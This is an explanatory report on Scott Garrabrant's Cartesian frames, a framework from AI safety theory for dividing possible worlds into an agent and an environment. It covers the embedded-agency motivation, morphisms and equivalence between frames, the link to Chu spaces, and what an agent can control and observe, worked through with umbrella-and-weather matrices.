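# Cartesian Frames and the Choice of a Boundary Between Agent and Environment

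## Why treat the line between agent and environment as a choice?

Cartesian frames are a mathematical framework for describing what an agent can bring about in the world. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published it in 2020. A Cartesian frame starts from a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could turn out at some chosen level of detail. It describes how those worlds result from two choices, one by the agent and one by the environment, although "choice" is used loosely for the environment, which includes the weather, other people and everything else the agent does not decide. The same worlds can be described in many such ways, so anyone who uses the framework has to decide where the agent ends. Much of the theory concerns what happens when that decision changes.

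### The standard picture

Most theories of rational action fix the line between agent and environment in their first definition. The agent takes an action, the environment sends back a perception, and the cycle repeats. Marcus Hutter calls this the cybernetic agent model. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent's action in cycle k depends on a policy p and on the history of all earlier actions and perceptions. Each perception consists of an ordinary observation and a reward.

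Hutter's first statement of the model, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), represents the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes on a second tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has its own working tape, and the two shared tapes are the only connection between them. The boundary is therefore built into the model, and the environment has no access to the agent's working tape.

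AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent for this arrangement. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs. A program remains a candidate if, given the actions so far, it would have produced the observations and rewards so far. A candidate of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. For each available action, AIXI computes the expected sum of rewards up to a final cycle, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest sum. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but it defines ideal behaviour almost completely.

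### An agent inside its world

Abram Demski and Garrabrant describe what this picture leaves out in a series of posts that began with *Embedded Agents* (2018) and in a paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", meaning that agent and environment are made of different stuff and interact only at fixed points. Wyeth and Hutter describe the same feature more exactly in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AIXI's policy is fixed, and no event in the environment can overwrite it.

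People and robots are more like Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an accurate model of the whole. It can reason about and alter itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

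Suppose two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences. When the first robot decides what to do, does it determine only its own movement, or the second robot's as well? Demski and Garrabrant say the answer depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

An embedded agent may also know itself well enough to be certain that it will not take some action A, so the probability P(A) is 0. The probability of a result B given A is usually calculated as P(B and A) divided by P(A), which is then 0/0, so the agent has no estimate of what A would have led to. AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses take actions as given inputs and predict only what the environment returns.

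It is clearer what dualism is than how much harm it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second agent running AIXI, it falls outside the class of environments that AIXI considers, so theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply. Losing that guarantee doesn't prove that the agent will behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as its perceptions, and noted that people had usually assumed it fails without proving it. They proved a failure for action sequences picked by an adversary: the predictor may never learn that each perception copies the action before it. They leave open whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. They also think well of an earlier variant, reflective AIXI, which puts the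 agent and its possible environments on the same level of computability but still keeps actions and perceptions separate. Some of dualism's problems can therefore be fixed without moving the boundary.

Garrabrant's remedy was to keep a division between agent and environment but to stop treating it as given.

### One match, two boundaries

Rohin Shah gives the example of a sports match in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment. If the agent is a team, the environment consists of the playing field and the other team. If the agent is a single player on that team, the environment also includes the player's teammates. Shah calls both of these valid ways to divide up what happens. The first suits a coach planning tactics, and the second suits a player who must guess whether a teammate will make a run.

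Moving the line between agent and environment can change results as well as vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, a step that pre-processes the incoming data can count as part of either the agent or the environment. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that the value functions, which score how good a situation is for the agent, differ between the two formulations, and that the same analysis can give different performance guarantees for the same problem.

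### Three claims about the boundary

A split is a particular division of a set of worlds into an agent's part and an environment's part. A split is privileged if facts about the world single it out as correct, whatever the description is for. The rest of this report is about whether any split is privileged. People who deny this may mean that many splits can be described, that no split is best for every purpose, or that the facts don't single out any split as correct.

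It is almost trivial that we can describe many splits between agent and environment. Shah, for example, writes down a frame in which the agent is the Earth's atmosphere. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the rest of the climate system "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. The world ends up hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. The frame is mathematically valid, but Shah immediately adds that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. So being able to write down a split is no reason to use it, and the reason for preferring a team or a player to the atmosphere must come from outside the definition.

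One reason may be that different boundaries are useful for different purposes. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto allow the boundary to sit in different places for different purposes, and they observe that a complicated robot may have many agents operating in it at once. On this account no split is better for every purpose, which the example of the coach and the player already makes plausible. But Sutton and Barto also say that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. They always count the calculation of rewards as external, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. On this view, we choose which decision-maker to study according to our purposes, but the extent of its control then seems to be a matter of fact.

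The remaining claim is that the facts pick out no split, so none is privileged. This does not follow from the claim about usefulness. A biologist may hold that a cell really does end at its membrane and still treat a whole colony as one unit when studying how it spreads. The claim about usefulness does not follow from this one either, since a boundary with no special standing might still suit every purpose anyone has. A boundary can also be blurred without being optional. Nobody can say to the metre where a mountain stops, but the next valley is still not part of it. Shah credits the work on embedded agency with making clear that no sharp line divides an agent from its environment, but this does not show that the boundary is a matter of choice.

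Garrabrant leans towards the strongest claim without arguing for it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first post in the series, presents the division between agent and environment as a way of conceptually carving up the world and denies that it is a basic feature of the world. In a footnote, Garrabrant also doubts that the world factors into any single "true" set of variables. The reason given is a family of puzzles in which an agent can simulate the predictor that is forecasting its behaviour, but Garrabrant says that the footnote will not justify the claim. Judging whether the mathematics justifies it requires some notation.

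### The notation

A set is a collection of distinct things, called its elements. For example, {run, wait} is the set whose two elements are run and wait. The expression x ∈ S means that x is an element of S, and S ⊆ W means that S is a subset of W, so every element of S is also in W. Throughout, W is the set of possible worlds. A property of the world is a subset of W, so "it rains" is the set of worlds in which it rains. For two sets A and E, the product A × E is the set of all pairs with one element from A and one from E. If A has two elements and E has four, A × E has eight pairs.

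A function f: X → Y assigns to each element of X exactly one element of Y. Several elements of X may be assigned the same element of Y. For example, the function that assigns each football match its final score sends many matches to 1–0.

A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together cover the whole set. Every function produces a partition if we group the elements it sends to the same value. For example, the function that sends each match to its score puts all the 1–0 matches in one part and all the 2–1 matches in another. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, Garrabrant describes a partition as the information content of a function once one ignores the target. Renaming every score would change the function but not the partition.

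The last item is the decision matrix, a table with a row for each choice, a column for each set of circumstances, and the result in the cell where they meet. A Cartesian frame with finitely many options is such a table with possible worlds as its entries. To see two splits of the same worlds, shrink the sports team to two players, Ana and Ben, who each run (r) or wait (w), and let the opponents either press (p) or sit back (s). Write a world as three letters, for Ana, Ben and the opponents in that order. With the team as the agent, the table has four rows and two columns:

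| Team | opponents press | opponents sit back |
|---|---|---|
| both run | rrp | rrs |
| only Ana runs | rwp | rws |
| only Ben runs | wrp | wrs |
| both wait | wwp | wws |

With Ana alone as the agent, Ben's choice moves from the rows into the columns:

| Ana | Ben runs, opponents press | Ben runs, opponents sit back | Ben waits, opponents press | Ben waits, opponents sit back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
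| Ana runs | rrp | rrs | rwp | rws |
| Ana waits | wrp | wrs | wwp | wws |

Both tables are correct and contain the same eight worlds, but they differ in what the agent can guarantee. The team can ensure that exactly one of its players runs, because two of its rows contain only worlds where that happens. Ana cannot ensure this, because each of her rows also contains worlds where both players run or both wait.

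### Where the framework came from

Garrabrant published the theory as twelve posts between 22 October and 11 November 2020 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the informal work on AI alignment appears. *Cartesian Frames*, a paper that followed in September 2021, presents the theory as a tool for decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of knowledge and belief. When announcing the paper, Garrabrant (2021) credited Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild with rewriting the material for philosophers. Mathematicians already knew the underlying objects as Chu spaces, but Garrabrant renamed them because interpreting them in terms of agency raises different questions about them.

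The slides for Garrabrant's 25 October 2020 talk, *Cartesian Frames*, list three "conceptual parents": Hutter's agent model, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. The motivation came from Hutter. Garrabrant wanted something that served the same purpose as the cybernetic model and kept the agent and environment, but treated the division between them as an approximation with known limits.

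The table comes from game theory, where a game can be written either as a tree, which records who moves when and who knows what, or as a table of complete strategies, which does not show the order of moves explicitly. In the ultimatum game used in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, one player offers the other 6 or 3 out of 12, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The proposer has two strategies in the table, and the responder has four, one for each combination of replies to the two offers. Garrabrant asks when one could recover the order of play and the players' information from such a table without its labels. The table would still contain clues such as the responder's full set of conditional replies.

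The method owes most to Pearl, who starts with a joint probability distribution over many variables and infers from its structure which variables cause which. Garrabrant similarly hoped to infer control, observation and time from the structure of a frame. Unlike Pearl, he did not want to assume that the worlds are already described by a given set of variables.

Garrabrant reasoned that if notions such as input, output and time are derived, they should tolerate approximation better and so become "less dependent on exactly how one draws the Cartesian boundary". For example, to apply the cybernetic model to a speaker, we have to decide whether the output is the movement of the mouth or the words. We can avoid that decision by describing the speaker in terms of the facts they can make true, which include facts of both kinds. The theory still takes choice as primitive. It assumes that an agent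 can freely pick any of its options, so, as Shah notes, nobody can apply a frame directly to deterministic physical laws. Within that limit, Garrabrant hoped to separate the features of agency that survive a change of description from those that depend heavily on how we divide up the world.

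## What is a Cartesian frame, and when are two frames the same?

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that assigns a world a·e in W to each pair of an agent option a and an environment option e. If A and E are finite, the frame's matrix is a table like the ones for Ana and her team, with a·e in row a and column e.

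A small example from Garrabrant's slides for *Cartesian Frames* has an agent who either carries an umbrella (u) or does not (n), and an environment that produces either rain (r) or sun (s). The agent decides without knowing the weather. There are four worlds. In ur, for instance, the agent has an umbrella and it rains. Garrabrant labels this frame C1:

| C1 | rain (r) | sun (s) |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella (u) | ur | us |
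| no umbrella (n) | nr | ns |

The image of a frame C, written Image(C), is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix. The image of C1 is all four worlds. If W also contained a world in which it snows, the same matrix would still be a frame over W, but the snowy world would be outside its image.

### What the rows and columns stand for

Garrabrant describes the rows as ways the agent can choose to be, and deliberately avoids calling them actions or outputs. They need not be motor outputs, such as raising an arm or printing a word. In one of his examples, an agent chooses whether to go for a walk or stay at home, and also whether to think about green or red. This agent has four options, even though the choice of colour involves no movement. The definition also doesn't mention time, so one option can cover a single moment or a whole year of decisions.

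The columns are just as flexible, since an environment option may be a state of affairs, like rain, or a rule for how the world responds to the agent. Newcomb's problem, which the paper *Cartesian Frames* uses to introduce decision matrices, shows why this matters. A predictor has put money in an opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and not a second box as well. The usual matrix has two rows, for taking one box or both, and two columns, for whether the opaque box is full or empty. Because · must assign a world to every pair of row and column, the matrix has a cell in which the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is full.

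Now suppose the predictor never makes mistakes, so this combination never occurs. We could keep the cell anyway, or we could write a frame with a single column, the rule "the box is full exactly when the agent takes it alone". In the second frame, the agent's choice determines what is in the box. Both matrices satisfy the definition, but they differ in what the agent's choice can affect. This is what people argue about in Newcomb's problem, and whoever writes down the matrix has to take a position on it first.

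### Factoring, loosely speaking

Garrabrant describes a frame as a way of factoring the possible worlds into an agent and an environment. In a strict factorization, the function · would be one-to-one, so that different pairs of options never give the same world, and onto, so that every world in W appears in the matrix. The definition requires neither property, although C1 has both. Shah's climate frame, for example, isn't one-to-one, because two of its four cells contain the neutral world.

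Requiring a strict factorization would rule out most interesting cases. If W had five worlds, the number of rows times the number of columns would have to be five. Either the agent would have five options and the environment one, so that the agent alone picked the world, or the agent would have one option and no influence. The interaction between agent and environment would also be rather dull, since each world would just be a record of what the two sides chose. The name "frame" suggests the looser idea. In linear algebra, a frame is like a basis for a space except that some of its vectors may be redundant, though Garrabrant means this only as an analogy.

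A and E can each be any size, including empty or infinite, although Garrabrant has said that he mostly imagines finite frames.

### Swapping the two sides

Every frame has a dual, which we get by exchanging the agent and the environment. The dual of C = (A, E, ·) is C\* = (E, A, ⋆), where e⋆a = a·e. This transposes the matrix, so the dual of C1 has the rows "rain" and "sun" and the columns "umbrella" and "no umbrella". It contains the same four worlds, but the weather now occupies the agent's position. Taking the dual twice gives back the original frame.

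Garrabrant's second post, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, acknowledges that taking the dual may be doing something strange, because "possible" need not mean the same thing for the agent and the environment. The umbrella is possible in the sense that the agent can choose it, while rain may be possible only in the sense that the agent doesn't know whether it will come. On that reading, the dual swaps choice and uncertainty, and the question "What will I do?" becomes "What situation am I in?". Any theorem about agents still has a corresponding theorem about environments, even if the environment doesn't choose anything.

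### Morphisms

To compare two frames over the same worlds, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), we need a way to connect them. Suppose the agent of C faces the environment of D. The agent picks an option a from A, and the environment picks an option f from F. Neither matrix has a cell for this pair, because C has no column f and D has no row a. We can either translate f into a column of C and look up the result in C, or translate a into a row of D and look up the result in D.

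A morphism from C to D is a pair of translations for which the two repairs always agree. Formally, it consists of a function g: A → B and a function h: F → E such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps the agent of C to the agent of D, and h goes in the opposite direction, from the environment of D to the environment of C. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* compares a morphism to an interface. The agent of C acts as if it were in C, the environment of D acts as if it were in D, and the resulting world is consistent with both.

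The paper *Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a driver choosing a road. Its "worlds" are numbers that measure how much she likes the outcome, which the definition permits because W can be any set. The seaside road has a fine view in the sun, loses the view under cloud, and makes her late in the rain. The highway is always fast and never scenic. She then discovers a road through the countryside that is fast and pretty in all weathers:

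| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| countryside | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her old frame C consists of the first two rows, and her new frame D has all three. In one morphism from C to D, g sends each old road to the same road in D, and h sends each kind of weather in D to the same weather in C. For the seaside road in the rain, a·h(f) is the entry in the old matrix and g(a)⋆f is the entry in the new one, and both are 1. The two entries also match for the other five pairs of road and weather.

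There is no morphism back from D to C. Such a morphism would have to send the countryside road to some row of C. The countryside road gives 6 in every weather, so that row would have to contain a 6 however the morphism translated the weather. Neither (1, 5, 7) nor (5, 5, 5) does.

This argument depends on the fact that row g(a) of D contains only worlds that appear in row a, though it may leave some out. This holds for every morphism because the morphism condition makes the entry of row g(a) in column f equal to the entry of row a in column h(f).

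### Is the target really stronger?

If row a contains only worlds where some property holds, then so does row g(a). Hence, when there is a morphism from C to D, the agent of D can guarantee everything that the agent of C can. Garrabrant (2020) proves this in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* and uses it to justify calling D's agent "at least as strong as" C's. In the dual of the umbrella frame C1, the row "rain" contains only rainy worlds, so the dual's agent, the weather, can guarantee rain. No row of C1 contains only rainy worlds, so there is no morphism from the dual to C1. Rob Bensinger had suggested that there is a morphism from the transpose of such a two-by-two frame to the frame itself, and Garrabrant corrected him for this reason.

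However, morphisms can distinguish frames whose agents can guarantee the same things. Suppose an agent and an environment each show one side of a coin, and the only possible worlds are "match" and "mismatch". The frame's rows are (match, mismatch) and (mismatch, match). In a second frame, the agent has only one option and the environment chooses the world, so the only row is (match, mismatch). Neither agent can guarantee a match or a mismatch, so their guarantees are identical. There is a morphism from the second frame to the first, but not from the first to the second, because that would require a column of the first frame with "match" in both rows, and no such column exists.

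An agent can have more options than another and still be weaker in this sense. One of Garrabrant's examples, translated into umbrella worlds, is a frame with the rows (ur, us, nr), (ur, us, ns) and (nr, ns, ur). It has a morphism to C1 that sends the first two rows to "umbrella" and the third to "no umbrella", and matches rain and sun to the first two columns. This frame's agent has three distinct options, while C1's agent has only two. It is weaker because the third column adds to each row a world that the matching row of C1 does not contain, so no option guarantees that the agent has an umbrella, and none guarantees that it goes without.

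An agent can ordinarily become stronger by gaining options or by losing possible environments. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates both with a student who can study for a test or ignore it. If she ignores it, she gets a C+. If she studies, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and, if she doesn't, on whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Yesterday she could also have decided to cheat for a certain A+. There are morphisms from today's frame to yesterday's, which has an extra row, and to the frame she would have if she knew the teacher was demanding, which has one column fewer. No morphism connects those two stronger frames in either direction, so neither the option to cheat nor the knowledge about the teacher counts as the greater advantage.

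"Stronger" here describes which outcomes the agent can secure or exclude, and it doesn't imply that the agent will be better off. In a zero-sum game, where the environment is an opponent who gains whatever the agent loses, removing environments (columns) can never worsen the result the agent can guarantee. In other settings, the missing column might have been the one the agent was hoping for, as when the student learns that she can rule out the easier teacher.

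Two different frames can have morphisms in both directions. Suppose an agent and an environment can make a deal if both want to, and otherwise get a default outcome. The rows of this frame are (deal, default) and (default, default). Ainsecond, smaller frame has a single cell, containing "default". We can get the small frame from the large one by having the environment promise to refuse, which gives a morphism from large to small, or by having the agent commit to refuse, which gives a morphism from small to large. Each agent is therefore "at least as strong" as the other, though only the agent in the large frame has any chance of a deal. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that describing morphisms in terms of strength conflates two notions here.

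Most pairs of large frames chosen at random have no morphism between them. Garrabrant knew of no efficient general way to tell whether a given pair has one. He conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete, which would make it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

### When two frames count as the same

Isomorphism is the strictest useful notion of sameness. Two frames are isomorphic if there is a morphism between them in which g and h both pair off elements one to one, with none left over. Isomorphic frames differ only in the names and order of their rows and columns.

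Garrabrant usually wants something looser. Suppose the agent in C1 could hold the umbrella in either hand, and the worlds didn't record which:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella in left hand | ur | us |
| umbrella in right hand | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

This frame has three rows and C1 has two, so they are not isomorphic. But the two umbrella rows lead to the same world whatever the weather, so in terms of W they are one option. The paper *Cartesian Frames* calls a frame biextensional if no two of its rows are identical and no two of its columns are identical. We get the biextensional collapse of a frame by merging all duplicate rows and all duplicate columns, in either order. Here the collapse is C1. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic.

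Two frames can be equivalent without looking much alike. For example, one frame has the rows (ur, us, us), (nr, ns, ns) and (ur, us, us), and another has the rows (nr, ns, nr), (ur, us, ur) and (nr, ns, nr). No relabelling turns one into the other, because the first contains the world us four times and the second contains it once. But both collapse to C1 when duplicate rows and columns are removed. The first repeats the umbrella row and the sun column, and the second repeats the no-umbrella row and the rain column.

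Homotopy equivalence is an alternative definition that uses morphisms and picks out the same pairs of frames. It requires a morphism in each direction such that a round trip takes every option to one with the same row and every environment to one with the same column. Going from the two-handed frame to C1 and back may turn the right hand into the left hand, which is allowed because their rows are identical. The frames with and without a deal fail this test because going from the large frame to the single cell and back turns seeking a deal into refusing one, and those rows differ.

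Equivalent frames have the same image. Garrabrant proves that their agents can also ensure, control and observe the same properties, in senses he defines precisely. The equivalence discards how many copies of each row and column a frame has. If we treated the columns of C1 as equally likely, duplicating the sun column would raise the chance of sun from a half to two thirds. Frames contain no probabilities, so Garrabrant can ignore this, but anyone who adds probabilities later has to base them on more than the number of columns.

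Garrabrant likes biextensional equivalence because it assumes less about what the options "really" are. Whether two options are the same depends only on the worlds they lead to. The walker who thinks about green or red has four different rows if the worlds include thoughts, but only two if they include just the walk and whether there are bears.

The boundary still matters, because equivalence removes redundancy within a split but not the differences between splits of the same worlds. Ana's frame and the frame for her team with Ben contain the same eight worlds, but one is a four-by-two matrix and the other is two-by-four. Neither has duplicates to remove, so they are not equivalent. There are exactly two morphisms from Ana's frame to the team's, one for each thing Ben might do, and none in the other direction.

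### Chu spaces

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, and their morphisms are called Chu transforms. The idea of a Chu space came from Michael Barr, who worked in category theory, the study of mathematical objects through the maps between them. His student Po-Hsiang Chu worked out the details in a master's thesis, which appeared as an appendix to a book by Barr in 1979. That version was very general, and mathematicians didn't take up the simple case, a matrix with entries from a set, as a subject of its own until more than a decade later.

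Mathematicians were interested in how much Chu spaces could represent. One example is a topological space, which is a set of points with certain subsets, called open sets, that describe which points are close to each other. We can write it as a matrix with a row for each point and a column for each open set, entering 1 if the point is in the set and 0 if it isn't. A continuous function from one space to another sends points forward. It also sends each open set of the second space backward to its preimage, the set of points that land in it, which must also be open. A point lands in an open set exactly when it belongs to that set's preimage. This is the morphism condition, and it makes the backward direction of h less surprising. Vaughan Pratt later showed that Chu spaces can represent a far wider range of structures, including groups, for which eight possible values for the matrix entries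 are enough.

Chu spaces also provide a model of linear logic, a system Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987 in which one cannot freely copy or discard an assumption. Garrabrant took much of his notation for combining frames from linear logic. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* says that most of its mathematics is standard. The interpretation of rows as things an agent could freely choose is new. *Cartesian Frames* connects this interpretation with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true.

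The matrix alone cannot determine the interpretation, since a topological space can also be written as a matrix, and its points don't choose anything. But the interpretation changes what a pattern in the matrix means. In topology, a column filled with 1s is the open set that contains every point. In a Cartesian frame, the entries are worlds, and if the agent stays dry in every world in a column, that column is an environment in which the agent stays dry whatever it chooses.

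## What can an agent control and observe within a frame?

We can read rows the same way as columns. If the agent has an umbrella in every world in a row, it can guarantee that it has one by choosing that row. Garrabrant bases his account of control on such guarantees, and his account of observation on how one row can combine parts of two others. Control and observation replace the outputs and inputs of Hutter's cybernetic model. We can work both out from the matrix, so both may change when we redraw the boundary.

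### Control

Let S be a property. The agent of a frame C = (A, E, ·) can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S. It can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S. It can control S if it can do both:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : some a in A has a·e ∈ S for every e in E}

Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : some a in A has a·e ∉ S for every e in E}

Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C), the properties that belong to both sets.

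The umbrella frame C1 has the rows (ur, us) and (nr, ns), so its agent can ensure {ur, us} (having an umbrella) and {nr, ns} (not having one). It can also ensure any set that contains one of these, such as "umbrella or sun". Garrabrant's slides for *Cartesian Frames* list seven ensurable properties: these two, the four sets of three worlds, and W. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are controllable, because the agent can't prevent the other five. To prevent {ur, us, nr}, for example, it would need a row that contained only ns.

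Controllables are sets of worlds, not actions, although the slides describe them as like outputs. Their definition does not separate what an agent does from what follows from it. If the worlds in W also specified whether the agent's papers stayed dry, and they were dry in every world with an umbrella, then the agent could ensure dry papers just as it can ensure an umbrella.

To ensure a property S, an agent needs a single row whose outcome is in S in every column, however unlikely we think that column is, and whether or not the agent knows which column it faces. An agent also cannot ensure a property that its environment can prevent. As Garrabrant notes, Ensure(C) and Prevent(C\*) never overlap, where C\* is the dual of C. If they did, a row entirely inside S and a column entirely outside S would share a cell, which would have to be both inside and outside S. Sometimes the agent cannot ensure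 a property and the environment cannot prevent it, as with a match in the coin game of the previous section.

### Observation

A substitute for inputs is harder to find, because a frame has no part, such as a camera or eyes, that receives them. Garrabrant instead starts from the fact that an input lets an agent's actions depend on it. An agent can observe S if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing one if S holds and the other if S does not.

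To state this exactly, let if(S, a₀, a₁) be the set of options a such that, for every e in E,

- if a·e ∈ S, then a·e = a₀·e
- if a·e ∉ S, then a·e = a₁·e.

Obs(C) is the set of all S such that, for every a₀ and a₁, if(S, a₀, a₁) contains at least one option a. The test for S applies to the world that a produces, not to the world that a₀ or a₁ would have produced.

In C1, rain is the property {ur, nr}. The policy "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" would need the row (ur, ns). C1 has no such row, so the agent cannot observe rain. Obs(C1) contains only the empty set and W. Every agent can observe these two because the empty set never occurs and W always does, so a policy that depends on either is the same as one of the original options.

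Garrabrant's second frame lets the agent see the weather before it decides:

| C2 | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella (u) | ur | us |
| no umbrella (n) | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if it rains (u↔r) | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if it is sunny (u↔s) | nr | us |

Now u and n combine into u↔r, or into u↔s in the other order. The options u and u↔s combine into u, since both include an umbrella in the sun and u also includes one in the rain. The other pairs also work, so Obs(C2) consists of the empty set, rain, sun and W. Besides whether it has an umbrella, the agent can now control {ur, ns}, the property that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains, and the opposite property {nr, us}.

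We can build C2 from C1 by cutting C1 into a rainy half, with the single column (ur, nr), and a sunny half, with the single column (us, ns). If the environment picks which half to play and the agent must have an answer ready for each, the agent has two choices for rain and two for sun. The four combinations are the rows of C2. Garrabrant proves that this works in general. An agent can observe S exactly when its frame is equivalent to one built this way from a frame with worlds only inside S and a frame with worlds only outside it. Cutting up and reassembling C2 gives C2 again, up to equivalence, but doing the same to C1 also gives C2, which is why C1 fails this test. Another equivalent test moves S into the agent and back out.

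Nothing in the matrix of C2 makes some rows basic actions and others policies built from them. We could take u and n as the basic actions and build the other two rows from them, but Garrabrant points out that we could equally start with "match the rain" and "match the sun". Always carrying an umbrella is then the complicated policy of matching the rain when it rains and the sun when it shines.

An agent can also observe whatever it could work out from what it observes. If it can observe S and T, it can observe "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". We get "not S" by swapping a₀ and a₁. For "S or T", we take an option a₂ that follows a₀ if S holds and a₁ otherwise, and then an option a₃ that follows a₀ if T holds and a₂ otherwise. The option a₃ follows a₀ if either property holds and a₁ if neither does. "S and T" follows from the other two. Most models of agents distinguish sensory data from the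 conclusions an agent draws from them, but this definition does not.

Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter uses a neural network to illustrate observation. If we think of the network as choosing its own parameters, and those parameters can be set to compute any function of its inputs, then the network observes its inputs in the sense that its behavior can depend on them in any way.

### A meteor, a bystander and a ruler

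In Garrabrant's third frame, a meteor (m) may strike before the agent is born. In that case nobody is there to carry an umbrella, and the world is just m:

| C3 | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us | m |
| no umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns | m |
| umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us | m |

This agent controls nothing, because every row contains m, so every property it can ensure includes m and every property it can prevent excludes m. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, the property that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor. Garrabrant considers counting ensurable properties as the agent's outputs, to avoid concluding that an agent has no outputs just because it might never have existed. He keeps the emphasis on controllables, partly because we can delete the meteor column and ask what the agent controls assuming no meteor comes.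 Deleting it gives C2, which has four controllable properties. The slides for *Cartesian Frames* list eight observable properties for C3, which are all the combinations of rain, sun and meteor.

The last two frames go back to the original four worlds. C4 belongs to a bystander who decides nothing:

| C4 | first | second | third | fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only option | ur | nr | us | ns |

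In C5, the agent of C1 and its environment have merged into a single agent that settles everything:

| C5 | the only environment |
|---|---|
| first option | ur |
| second option | nr |
| third option | us |
| fourth option | ns |

The bystander can ensure only W and can prevent only the empty set, so it controls nothing. But it can observe all sixteen subsets of W. It has only one option, so for any subset S, the policy "do this if S holds, and otherwise do this" is that same option.

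The ruler in C5 can ensure every property except the empty set. It can prevent every property except W, because it can choose a world outside any smaller set. For example, choosing ur prevents {nr, us, ns} and all its subsets. (Garrabrant's post gave the single worlds as the largest preventable properties here, and a commenter pointed out that they should be the sets of three.) The ruler therefore controls fourteen of the sixteen properties. It observes only the empty set and W.

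### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

C4 and C5 are extreme cases of a general rule. Garrabrant derives the rule from the lemma that if an agent can observe S, every column of its matrix lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

To prove this, suppose the agent can observe S but some column e is mixed. Then the agent has an option x with x·e inside S and an option y with y·e outside S. Because it can observe S, it also has an option a that follows y if S holds and x if S does not. If a·e is inside S, then a·e = y·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = x·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column can be mixed.

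The agent would have to put down its umbrella if it has one and pick one up if it has none, all in a single choice. Shah compares this to the sentence "this sentence is false". Mathematicians call such reasoning a diagonal argument. It assumes that someone has an ability and then uses that ability to construct a case where it fails. In C1, the agent couldn't observe rain because it lacked two rows, which we added to make C2. Here, no row we could add would help, because the policy it would have to implement is contradictory.

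Therefore, no property is both controllable and observable, provided the environment has at least one option. If the agent controls S, it has a row x entirely inside S and a row y entirely outside S. In any column e, x·e is inside S and y·e is outside it, so the column is mixed and the agent can't observe S.

The proviso matters because any claim about "every column" is trivially true in a matrix with no columns. An agent with at least one option would then ensure, prevent and observe every property at once. Garrabrant shows that such frames are the only exceptions.

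A companion theorem covers properties that an agent can ensure, whether or not it can also prevent them. If an agent can both ensure and observe S, then S is inevitable, meaning that every world in the matrix is in S. Suppose W also contained a snowy world that appeared nowhere in the matrix of C1. C1's agent could then ensure and observe that it doesn't snow, but only because snow is impossible in C1.

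The column lemma gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for observation. In C1 the weather is constant down each column, but the agent still can't observe it. The lemma also implies that if an agent can observe S, and the frame contains worlds both inside and outside S, then some column lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. These columns are rows of the dual frame, so the environment controls S. The converse fails in C1, where the environment controls whether it rains but the agent has no way to respond to the weather.

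| Frame | Rows and columns | Controllable properties | Observable properties | "It rains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| C2 | 4 × 2 | 4 | 4 | observable |
| C3 | 4 × 3 | 0 | 8 | observable |
| C4 | 1 × 4 | 0 | 16 | observable |
| C5 | 4 × 1 | 14 | 2 | controllable |

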